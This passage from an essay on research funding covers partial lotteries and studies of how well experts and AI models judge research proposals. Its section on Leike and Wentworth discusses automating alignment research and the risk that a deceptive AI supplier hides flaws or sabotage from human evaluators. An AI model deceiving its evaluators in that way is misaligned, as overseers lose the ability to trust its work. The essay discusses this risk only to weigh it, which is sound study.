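If a proposal has two rivals, and they have a 30% and a 10% chance of being at least as good, its expected rank is 1 + 0.3 + 0.1, or 1.4. The method also gives each proposal a 50% credible interval, a range with an even chance of containing its true rank. The funder sets a provisional line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford. Proposals whose intervals cross the line go into the draw.

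Heyard and colleagues tried this on fellowship applications from February 2020. In medicine, where the SNSF could fund seven of the 14 proposals under discussion, the method would have funded five outright and chosen two of the next four by lottery. In science and engineering, it would also have chosen two of four by lottery. The other three panels had a clear enough gap at the funding line that they needed no lottery, so chance would have decided only four of 32 fellowships.

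The draws are small partly by design. Heyard and colleagues describe the 50% interval as a political choice to keep them small, because lotteries are controversial. A wider 95% interval would send more proposals into the draw. The intervals also reflect only one panel's votes, so they understate how much the ranking could change with different reviewers.

A sharp boundary around the draw creates a new problem, because a proposal just outside it has no chance and one just inside might have a chance of one in three. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, tested existing lottery designs on real scores from the SNSF and two machine-learning conferences. Changing one review by one point could shift a proposal's chance of selection by more than 0.3. They suggest letting the chance rise steadily with the score:

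chance of funding = w × score + b, but never below 0 or above 1

The funder chooses the slope w, then sets b so that the chances add up to the number of awards. In one of their examples, scores run from 0 to 1, there are two awards, w = 2 and b = −0.6. A proposal scoring 0.4 then has a 20% chance of funding, and one scoring 0.7 has an 80% chance. Unlike an equal draw, this method uses some of the information in a weak score, without letting a tiny difference in scores decide who gets funded.

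### How applicants responded

The British Academy, which funds humanities and social science research in the UK, has used a lottery since 2022 for grants of up to £10,000. Its Fellows check each application against a quality threshold, and the Academy draws the winners from those that pass. In *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), the Academy reports that applications rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 per round, and that about 60% pass the check. In the 2025–26 awards, 19% of applicants won a grant, so those who passed had about a one-in-three chance if the pass rate was still 60%.

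Under the lottery, the share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%. But their share of applications also rose, from 13% to 19%, so the gap between the two shares stayed at two percentage points. The lottery seems to have affected who applied more than it affected applicants' chances of winning. A fair draw favours no group on average, so any real gap that remains must come from the quality check.

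The extra applications also offset some of the time the lottery saves, because assessors have to check nearly twice as many.

New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which make up about 2% of its spending. Reviewers still decide the outcome of most applications. Between 2013 and 2019 they rejected 308 of 394, and the council funded 56 of the other 86. In two of those years it had enough money for every application that passed review.

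### Objections to lotteries

A common objection to lotteries is that funders of public research should be able to give reasons for their choices. Barnett (2016), in *Funding by Lottery*, suspected that few funders had tried lotteries because agency staff and politicians found them unpalatable. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* warns that lotteries could damage public trust. It lists NSF and Germany's main research funder among the funders that had explored partial lotteries but not introduced them.

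A funder that uses a lottery can still explain why each proposal entered the pool, publish the odds and let an outsider watch the draw. It can't explain why one good proposal beat another, but a panel's explanation for a one-point difference may not mean much either. Staff and politicians would also have less influence over awards under a lottery than under the discretion NIH has recently given its institutes, although they could still affect which proposals enter the pool.

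Applicants might also prepare less carefully if extra work beyond the threshold no longer improved their chances. An ecologist's paper, *Why can't we make research grant allocation systems more consistent?*, calls this worry highly convincing. Some of the lost work would be salesmanship, but some would be thinking that improves the research. In the German teaching scheme, reviewers said the proposals were about as good as they had expected. This is weak evidence against the worry, because applicants there wrote their full proposals after the draw and still had to compete on quality. The British Academy's steady pass rate is slightly better evidence, provided its Fellows haven't lowered their standards.

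Lotteries could also leave large research groups with damaging gaps in funding, as *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* points out. Under Fang and Casadevall's plan, a scientist with a one-in-three chance in each draw would have about a 30% chance of losing three times in a row and going a year without the grant. The plan would let program officers help people who repeatedly qualify but lose.

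Applicants are divided over lotteries, and their views depend on the kind of grant. A quarter of the Explorer Grant applicants surveyed in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* thought random allocation was inappropriate for those grants. Support was lower for other types of grant, and higher among applicants who had won funding than among those who had not. In the German teaching scheme, 49.6% of applicants preferred the early lottery and 47.8% preferred ordinary review, but only 35% thought the lottery was fairer. The British Academy's chief executive told Times Higher Education (*Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*, 2025) that rejected applicants had become more accepting of the result.

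### Can a lottery test the reviewers?

A lottery can also produce evidence that ordinary review can't, but what it tests depends on who enters the draw.

| Funder | Proposals in the draw | What later results can test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health Research Council, New Zealand | All that pass the panel | Whether a grant helps its recipient |
| British Academy | All that pass the quality check | Whether a grant helps its recipient |
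| SNSF | Those near the funding line | Whether a grant helps applicants near the line |
| Volkswagen Foundation | All that pass, including the jury's favourites | Whether the jury's favourites do better than a random selection |

In New Zealand, researchers followed 88 applicants in a funding lottery for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers, but the 95% interval ran from 0.67 to 1.39. Oxford's Health Economics Research Centre, which took part in the study, calls the results inconclusive and plans to use British Academy data next. Even a precise estimate from this comparison would show only the effect of receiving the money.

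The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder independent of the carmaker, designed its lottery so that it could also test its jury. Walsweer's *Give Chance a Chance* describes the first draw, in 2017, for grants of up to €120,000 for risky research. Staff shortlisted 119 of 594 anonymous applications. The jury rejected 34 of those and picked 17 winners from the remaining 85. The foundation then drew 17 projects by lot from all 85, including the jury's picks. Five projects were chosen both ways, so it funded 29 in total. Because the draw covered all 85, the 17 drawn projects were a random sample of the applications the jury considered acceptable.

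The two groups did about equally well over the life of the programme. Knoke reports in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that 60% of the projects in each group led to publications, and that the groups produced similar numbers of patent applications. *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), from DORA, a campaign to reform research assessment, reports that the effects on later funding and careers were also similar. The foundation concludes that the lottery increased diversity without reducing quality.

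The programme was too small to support that conclusion. It funded 117 projects in the lottery years, about half of them through the draw. With some 60 projects in each group, even if the observed publication rates were equal, the 95% interval for the difference would be about ±18 percentage points. If the jury were as good as NIH's panels at ranking good applications, its top fifth should do better than a random draw by only 0.12 standard deviations (0.088 × 1.40). A comparison of this size would detect that difference about one time in ten. Detecting it 80% of the time would take around 1,000 projects in each group.

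Several funders could reach that number by pooling their results. Austria's science fund has a similar programme that awards half its grants by review and half by lottery, according to Times Higher Education's *German funder sees early success in grant-by-lottery trial*. Funders could also learn more from each award by using Goldberg and colleagues' design, which would fund some proposals at many different scores. Researchers would know each proposal's chance of selection, so they could correct for it and estimate how outcomes change with the score. None of these designs could test how well reviewers recognise bad proposals, because those never enter the draw.

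## Is judging a research direction easier than choosing one?

Whether a funder uses a panel, a manager or a lottery, somebody else has to come up with the proposals. If judging research were easier than coming up with it, a funder could leave that work to people or machines more capable than itself and still control the results. Judging is certainly quicker, but it can be done poorly, and how poorly depends on what the judge is trying to find out.

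### Checking an answer and judging a plan

A hard Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but checking a finished grid takes a minute or two, because you only have to confirm that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses Sudoku to illustrate the difference in difficulty between producing a piece of work and judging it, which other researchers call the generator–verifier gap. The gap can be even wider for a machine-checked proof. Mathematicians may need years to find one, but a computer can test each step against fixed rules, and the people who rely on the proof don't have to understand it.

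The value of a research proposal depends on results that don't exist yet, so it can't be checked like a completed grid or proof, which contains everything the checker needs. Anyone judging the proposal has to forecast those results, as the scientist who wrote it did.

Spotting a fatal flaw in a proposal is much easier than ranking sound proposals. If a trial needs 500 patients with a rare disease and the hospital sees 20 a year, one reviewer who notices can get the proposal rejected, and the others can easily confirm the objection. Ranking sound proposals is harder because no single fact settles which will turn out best.

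Noticing that a better direction is missing is harder still, because the judge has to think of it. Route planning is similar. Checking that a round trip through 20 towns is shorter than 1,000 km takes a minute, but confirming that it is the shortest possible trip requires ruling out about 60 quadrillion others. Clever methods can do this without trying each one, but no known method is quick for every map.

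Even a good judge can choose only from the directions on the list. Suppose the value of possible research directions follows a bell curve. A perfect judge who sees three random directions will pick one that is, on average, 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. A judge who sees 100 directions will do slightly better, averaging 1.0, even if their ratings correlate at only 0.4 with the true values.

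### Leike's case for delegating research

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made an influential argument for relying on the generator–verifier gap. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) argues that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields, including alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The plan was to build an automated researcher to speed up this work while people concentrated on evaluating its output.

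In the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said OpenAI had committed 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this plan, through a new team that aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years. He told 80,000 Hours that the ease of evaluation was the reason to expect so much from automating alignment research.

Leike's everyday examples include football fans, who can see who is winning without being able to play at that level, and shoppers, who can compare phones they couldn't build. For research, Leike used the NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and on 94% for the papers singled out for talks or special attention.

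This shows that reviewing takes few resources, but it is weaker evidence that reviewing is accurate. Committees choosing at random would have agreed on 65% of the decisions. The 94% seems to include all the papers that neither committee singled out, and random choices would have produced about the same figure. The committees were also judging finished papers, not proposals.

Leike acknowledged that evaluation is sometimes harder than generation. It is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a signature is genuine, and a flaw that someone has hidden on purpose may be very hard to find. Leike also left open how much easier evaluation is without feedback from the real world. If a programmer can't safely run code that might contain sabotage, rewriting the code could be easier than finding the hidden flaw. Someone judging a research proposal is always in a similar position, because nobody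 has run the experiment yet.

Leike expected large gains from working on better-chosen problems, but he also wrote that choosing them was probably the part of the work he would least like to entrust to models that might not be aligned. The argument is therefore much stronger for finished research than for choosing a direction.

Leike added that if people can't evaluate alignment research, human researchers will struggle too, because anyone who solved the problem couldn't convince the others. This is a good argument about finished solutions, but it matters less for proposals, because a scientist who can't persuade a panel can sometimes do the experiment anyway and show the result, as Marshall did by swallowing the bacterium that causes ulcers.

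### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues that checking is not easier than producing in general. Many of the mathematical examples come from NP, a class of problems defined as those whose solutions are quick to check, so checking is easy there by definition. Outside that class, checking can be harder than producing. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

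Defenders of delegation reply that if it isn't clear that a program stops, the buyer can reject it and ask for a clearer one. A second expert or another AI system can also look for hidden flaws, and confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out is usually much easier than finding it. Wentworth answers that a supplier who wants to deceive will look for a program that seems obviously fine but isn't. Confirming one flaw also doesn't show that there are no others.

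In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces a wider disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to this point. If checking is generally easy, people can delegate almost any task. Wentworth doubts that checking is easy even for ordinary household goods, which can have flaws their buyers never notice. The natural reply is that a bad refrigerator counts against delegation only if building a better one would have been easier for the buyer than noticing the flaw.

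The defenders have the better argument about spotting fatal flaws, as long as the proposer isn't trying to deceive anyone. But a funder that sent back every unclear proposal would reject ideas whose soundness is hard to demonstrate in advance, probably including many of the unusual ones.

Neither side's argument helps much with ranking sound proposals. A program's code already determines whether it stops, even if nobody can work out the answer, while a project's success also depends on facts that nobody has discovered. Wentworth's doubts are most persuasive for directions that nobody has proposed, because sending a proposal back won't reveal them. Each side may therefore be right about a different part of the job. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* takes a similar view, that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others.

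### Do authors know more than reviewers?

*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of submissions to ICML 2023, a large machine-learning conference. Before the papers were reviewed, the researchers asked authors who had submitted several to rank their own by quality, and 1,342 authors ranked 2,592 papers. The researchers later found citation records for 1,527 of these papers and counted the citations each received over 16 months. For each author, they compared citations for the papers the author ranked first and last, then did the same for the papers reviewers scored highest and lowest.

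| Average citations | Accepted papers, best-rated | Accepted papers, worst-rated | Rejected papers, best-rated | Rejected papers, worst-rated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authors' own rankings | 27.4 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Reviewers' final scores | 25.6 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

The papers that authors ranked first received about twice as many citations as the ones they ranked last. Citation differences based on reviewers' scores were smaller and not statistically significant. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were at least one author's top-ranked paper, and 14 had the highest reviewer score among an author's papers.

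For accepted papers, the authors' advantage over reviewers depends largely on one paper with 979 citations. Its authors ranked it first, but reviewers scored it below the authors' other submissions. The comparison covers 280 authors, so if the paper appears only once, it adds about 3.5 citations to an average. Without it, the gap for authors' rankings would shrink from 13.5 to about 10 citations, while the gap for reviewers' scores would grow from 7.9 to about 11.4. The authors deserve credit for picking out that paper, but one success is weak evidence that authors are generally better at finding breakthroughs.

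The authors' advantage is more convincing for rejected papers, where no single paper influences the result so much. But separating accepted from rejected papers narrows the range of reviewers' scores, which puts reviewers at a disadvantage. Wang found that reviewers' scores did help predict citations among papers rejected by another conference.

Authors probably know things that reviewers don't, such as which results held up in every experiment and which needed a lot of adjustment. They can also influence the outcome by putting more work into their favourites. Su and colleagues found the same pattern after excluding authors' citations of their own work, and favourites had appeared online only four days earlier on average. These checks don't rule out extra effort, such as giving more talks about a favourite or writing better software for it.

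These authors had also finished the research, so the study can't show whether they could have predicted which projects would work before starting them. ICML planned to use self-rankings in its decisions for the first time in 2026. Authors can't rank all their papers first, but they may be less candid once the rankings affect which papers are accepted.

People who make something aren't always its best judges. Berg (2016) asked 339 circus professionals to forecast how well new acts would do with audiences. According to Roberto's (2016) summary of the study, more than 13,000 audience members judged the acts. Performers were the best at predicting the success of each other's acts, but were not very good at predicting the success of their own. Managers were not very good at it either, and tended to undervalue novel acts. Government Executive's *The Best Judge of An Employee's Ideas Isn’t a Boss,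 but Coworkers* (2016) reports that managers did no better than people with no circus background.

The circus and conference results may be compatible. An author who overrates all of their own papers can still rank them correctly, but a performer who overrates their own act will misjudge how it compares with other people's. A funder choosing between scientists also has to compare different people's work, as in the circus study, so it can't find the best idea by asking each applicant how good their own is.

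### How well do experts forecast experiments?

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) tested forecasting more directly. Nearly 10,000 online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, under 18 sets of instructions. Some sets offered pay based on output, and others used comparisons with other workers or appeals to social motives. The researchers showed 208 academics the results for three sets and asked them to predict how hard people would work under the other 15.

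The experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. More citations, higher academic rank and experience with the topic didn't improve accuracy. Experts were better than non-experts at predicting the level of effort but no better at ranking the versions, and ranking is closer to what a funding panel does. In every group, individual forecasters' rankings had an average correlation of about 0.4 with the results. The correlation was 0.83 for the experts' combined ranking and 0.95 for the online workers' combined ranking.

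If the correlation rises from 0.4 for one expert to 0.83 for the whole group, the formula linking reliability and prediction implies that one expert's forecasts had a reliability of about 0.23. That is within the range for individual reviewers in the Norwegian grant data, so these forecasters were about as noisy as grant reviewers. But once the noise was averaged out, the economists' shared opinion was close to the truth, while the shared opinion of NIH reviewers seems to have a correlation of only about 0.2 with later citations among good applications.

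The results of the key-pressing experiment were much easier to forecast than those of a research project. The versions differed by only about a paragraph of instructions, and the forecasters knew exactly what each version involved. About 550 people took part in each one, so chance had little effect on the results. A funded project has one team, which may change its plan halfway through.

A broader set of studies gives similar results. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyses 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was quite informative, though forecasters expected larger effects than the experiments found. Expertise in the field again made no difference, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

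Experts did much worse when they had to choose between research ideas. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from AI papers and recorded which had done better on most of the tests in the paper. They asked 25 researchers to predict the winner for 45 pairs in areas such as reasoning and AI agents, with five people judging each pair. The majority was right 48.9% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. Taking only the most accurate person on each topic raised this to 60%, but the luckiest of five people guessing at random on nine pairs would get almost 70% right on average, so the higher figure isn't evidence of skill.

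With 45 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 34% to 63%, so the experts could have had modest skill. Wen and colleagues describe these pairs as a challenging subset, and each judgement took only nine minutes on average. But this is one of the most direct tests of whether experts can rank proposals that someone already thought worth trying, and averaging five opinions didn't help.

### What carrying out an idea reveals

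Unlike most studies of peer review, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) controlled who carried out each project and how closely they followed the proposal. It randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea for a new way of prompting language models, within topics the researcher had chosen. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024, generated the other 24. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the central method. They spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. Then 58 reviewers judged the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

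| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

As proposals, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on every measure. Their scores then fell much further than those of the human ideas, and the final differences between the two groups were not statistically significant. The model is too old for this to show how good AI ideas are now, but it does show that reviewers can clearly prefer one group of proposals and lose that preference once they see the results.

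Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" but gave a favourable view that assumed the experiments would succeed. Their scores therefore partly reflected how exciting a success would be rather than how likely it was. NIH asks its reviewers for an impact score that is closer to a forecast, but they may also assume that the method will work.

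After the experiments, almost all the reviewers discussed how well the method had performed. They also noticed missing comparisons with rival methods, poorly chosen measures and high computing costs, which reviewers of the proposals had rarely mentioned. A careful reader could have caught some of these problems earlier, such as one AI idea's need for a dataset that didn't exist. So even spotting flaws, the easiest part of judging an idea, became easier once somebody had tried it.

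Six of the AI ideas included plans for evaluation by human experts or native speakers. The researchers weakened these ideas by using automatic scoring instead, to save time and money. Leaving those six out didn't change the main result.

Overall scores for individual ideas before and after execution had a correlation of only 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas, so the steady averages for human ideas don't show that reviewers judged each idea correctly. These correlation estimates are very imprecise. The 95% interval for human ideas runs from about −0.3 to 0.6, so the first scores could have been useless or fairly informative. Different reviewers scored the ideas before and after execution, and their ordinary disagreement would also have weakened the correlation.

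## How well do AI models judge and choose research directions?

AI models now write and score research proposals, and in 2026 several teams tested how well they do each. The results seem to conflict. The best model in one test chose experiments more than twice as efficiently as human experts, while almost every model in another did about as well as chance. Much of the difference comes from how the right answer was defined in each test.

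### Agreeing with AI safety researchers

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models share experienced researchers' opinions of AI safety proposals. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They spent about ten minutes on each proposal in total.

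Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher preferred the same proposal as the two people in the other pair. Before the discussions, they agreed 53% of the time. When researchers were strongly confident in their judgements after the discussions, they agreed 68% of the time.

Leaving out the less confident judgements, which made up more than four fifths of the total, probably contributed more to that rise than discussion did. Across all judgements, agreement was 49% after discussion, slightly lower than before. Among the confident ones it rose from 59% to 68%, but with only about 70 comparisons at each stage, the difference could be due to chance. Grant panels show a similar pattern, with discussion increasing agreement within a panel but not between panels.

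The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The 19 models they tested scored between about 41% and 60%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 did best.

If 19 people tossed coins for 92 pairs, their scores would typically range from about 40% to about 60%, so the results as a whole look a lot like guessing. Baig and colleagues put each model's margin of error at around ten percentage points.

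Fable 5 was probably not just guessing, though. It got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. Fable 5's judgments may therefore match the researchers' taste more closely than its overall score suggests.

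Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, even though they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. They may still have some skill at judging proposals, because with only 92 pairs, a model that would be right 55% of the time in the long run could easily score 50%. *Ideation Arena* (2026) has expert opinions on more than 6,000 pairs of ideas, enough to reduce the margin of error to one or two points if the pairs were independent.

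The comparison with humans is also uneven because the researchers whose judgments produced the 77% figure had talked to a colleague about the proposals, while the models judged them without discussion. The 77% also applies only to pairs that somebody found easy to rank. On the full set of proposals, the researchers barely agreed with each other, so there was little shared opinion for a model to match.

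### Scoring grant applications

Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, used a much larger set of expert opinions, the scores for 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. Because the applications were confidential, they had to use fairly small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run offline. They gave the models only the sections on the project's vision and approach.

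The best model was Google's Gemma 3 27B. The average of ten of its scores had a correlation of 0.19 with an individual reviewer's score, while two reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.24 with each other. By the formula linking reliability and prediction, the model's correlation with the reviewers' shared opinion would be just under 0.4, and a single reviewer's would be 0.49. Gemma did quite well for a small model that read only part of each application.

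The model's scores matched those of panel members less well, with a correlation of 0.14, compared with 0.38 between two members. But the members had read the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, so they shared information that the model didn't have. They also scored only shortlisted applications, and this narrower range would make agreement with the model harder to detect.

Thelwall and colleagues calculate that a funder using Gemma to choose between two applications would pick the experts' preferred one 57–61% of the time. They suggest using models to help find the weakest applications or to replace one of several reviewers. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain already uses models to help find weak applications. Two experts briefly check the applications that its models score lowest, and the foundation rejects an application without full review only if both experts also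 find it weak.

Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, had models score 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with the experts' scores, and the best model's had 0.33. But a 1997 study of the same competition had found that women needed to be much more productive than men to get the same score from the experts. A model that matched the experts perfectly would have reproduced that bias and been rated fully accurate.

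### Recognising unsound experiments

The safety researchers and grant reviewers gave their overall opinion of a proposal. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked at a narrower and probably easier judgement: whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. They turned 1,099 papers submitted to the ICLR conference into proposals by removing the results. They labelled each proposal sound or unsound based on the conference reviewers' soundness scores, and left out papers with middling scores or too much disagreement between reviewers.

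On average, the 12 models approved 92% of the sound proposals but also 74% of the unsound ones. Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, which cut approvals to 36% of the sound proposals and 20% of the unsound ones. The models became harsher but no better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones, as the gap between the two approval rates went from 18 percentage points to 16.

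The conference reviewers had seen the results, so their verdicts may be an unfair standard for someone reading only a proposal. To check this, 12 machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. The table compares these experts' verdicts and the models' verdicts with those of the conference reviewers. The experts' row is calculated from percentages that Ho and colleagues report for different groups of proposals.

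| Who judged the 327 proposals | Approved if reviewers called it sound | Approved if reviewers called it unsound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average model, ordinary instructions | 84% | 65% |
| Average model, strict instructions | 27% | 16% |
| Human experts | 58% | 8% |

The experts were strict, but they separated the two groups far better than the models did, even though they hadn't seen the results either. This suggests that a proposal contains evidence about its soundness that the models mostly missed. Even the best models were well behind the experts. However, these were the clearer cases, and because only one expert read each proposal, the experiment doesn't show how much experts would agree.

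Models can catch very obvious flaws. Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and replaced their experiments with ones that didn't fit the hypothesis. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 approved 77% of the originals but only 1% of the altered versions. More capable models have since replaced all 12 models in the study, and nobody appears to have published results for the newer ones on this test.

### Predicting results

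A model could disagree with experts because it is better than they are at predicting what will work. Testing this requires comparing both the model's and the experts' predictions with actual research results.

Wen and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether a model could beat experts at picking the better of two AI methods. Their 25 experts were right only 48.9% of the time. The researchers trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 pairs of methods with known results and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It was right on 64.4% of the pairs the experts judged. Ready-made models, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing on the full test set, even with the same search tool.

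The trained model got 29 of the experts' 45 pairs right and the experts got 22, a difference that chance could plausibly explain. The model was right on 77% of the 1,585 pairs in the full test set, which is large enough that the margin of error is only about two points. All of those pairs were published after the model's original training data ended. It scored 63.6% on ideas that nobody had published yet. Published comparisons may be easier to predict because researchers tend to publish methods that beat the alternatives.

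These models are from 2025, so their exact scores matter less than the difference from training. A model that learned to copy these experts perfectly would have scored 48.9% on the 45 pairs, and one trained on results probably did better.

*TastyBench*, a 2025 project by Parv Mahajan and two co-authors, compares a model's ranking of 38 papers with how quickly those papers gained citations. With so few papers, a correlation would have to be at least 0.32 to be statistically significant. The correlation between NIH scores and citations among good applications is only about 0.09, so a model could be considerably better than an NIH panel and still appear to have no skill on this test. The test also uses papers about finished research rather than proposals.

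### Choosing the next experiment

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) judged a model's choice of experiments by the results. They created eight machine-learning tasks of the kind that AI companies work on, such as selecting training data. The model under test decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI agent wrote the code and reported the results. The model could use those results to plan further experiments until it had used 40 hours of computing time on one high-end chip. At least two human experts, from a group of 24, tried each task with the same coding agent and the same limit on computing time, and the best human attempt became the baseline.

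The main measure is a multiplier, which is the computing time the expert needs to reach a certain score divided by the time the model needs. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about $280 each on average, compared with about $9,100 for an expert's.

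Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final solutions relative to the expert's has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. Much of the recent progress therefore seems to come from reaching good solutions sooner.

The models worked on a problem someone else had chosen and got a quick, reliable score after each experiment, two advantages that someone choosing a research direction usually lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, chance could explain the drop. The comparison also favored the experts, who had worked with the scores visible.

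The models handled random variation worse than the best experts did. Those experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Someone who mistakes luck for progress can waste months on a poor direction, but the mistake wastes less time when the next experiment takes only an hour or two.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model check 540 of the submissions for originality. Most of them tuned or combined known methods, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so the result isn't evidence that models are less inventive than people. But the 2.3 is a poor measure of skill at finding a new approach.

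### Choosing the question

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. The models had to come up with both a question and a way to answer it. The test, SnyderBench, compares their proposals with shortened versions of papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist and Hall's former adviser. PhD students and AI models judged each pair without knowing which proposal was Snyder's.

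The graders thought GPT-4's research designs were better than Snyder's only 9% of the time. Almost all the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models released in 2026 produced designs that the graders preferred to Snyder's more than half the time. But the graders generally thought the models' questions would teach them less about politics.

The result for designs is impressive, but many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and standards for this kind of study have risen since. The models had also read summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers. Nobody carried out the proposed studies, so a design could win even if the data it needed were unusable.

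The result for questions is harder to interpret because the human graders did not consistently agree on which were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether people value a research question partly because a person thought of it. If so, a model couldn't close the gap by improving its questions. A simpler possibility is that graders care about different parts of politics. In either case, a model trained to please one grader might do no better with another.

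*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead compared models' ideas with the research that scientists later published. Six models searched the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers then measured how far those proposals covered the ideas in papers from January to August 2026. The proposals covered the papers' ideas only 18% as much as the papers covered one another's. The models often chose the same problems as the scientists but rarely the same methods.

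This result need not contradict SnyderBench, where the models were better at methods than at questions, because the two tests measure different things. If a model chose a common problem and solved it in a new and better way, it would win on design in SnyderBench, but its method would count as a miss in IdeaTaste. In IdeaTaste, a model also gets credit for choosing a problem that other people worked on, even if the problem isn't very important.

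Similarity to next year's papers is a doubtful measure of taste. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched more human ideas than any other, but expert reviewers rated its proposals lowest. The scientists also had an advantage, because someone publishing in August could have read papers from January, while the models' library ended the previous December.

The expert reviews are more informative. Eleven reviewers rated 96 AI proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without being told which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 39 overall and the papers 49. The gap was largest in the ratings for likelihood of success, where the proposals averaged 50 and the papers 71. Proposals with no human counterpart did worst on this measure, averaging 47, so most of them probably weren't good ideas that scientists had overlooked.

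Part of the gap in expected success may arise because scientists tend to publish a method after it has worked. Many of their failed ideas never appear, while the AI proposals hadn't been filtered this way. The reviewers also labelled the AI proposals as AI-written 86% of the time, so the blinding was only partly effective. The six models were mostly small or inexpensive, so the results are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do.

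### Why agreement with experts is a weak target

The models did best when they could run an experiment, see the result and try again. This may be the main reason TasteVal's results differ so much from TASTE's. A researcher with mediocre judgement can make good progress if mistakes do little harm and quickly become obvious, but someone judging a proposal has to get it right without any feedback. So neither strong results on TasteVal nor weak results on TASTE show how well a model would choose a five-year research programme.

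TASTE's results are hard to interpret for another reason, which is that nobody has carried out the proposals. We don't know whether the ones that the researchers preferred would have produced better research. If a model's scores have a correlation of a with the experts' scores, and the experts' scores have a correlation of v with later success, the model's own correlation with success must lie between

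a × v − √((1 − a²)(1 − v²)) and a × v + √((1 − a²)(1 − v²))

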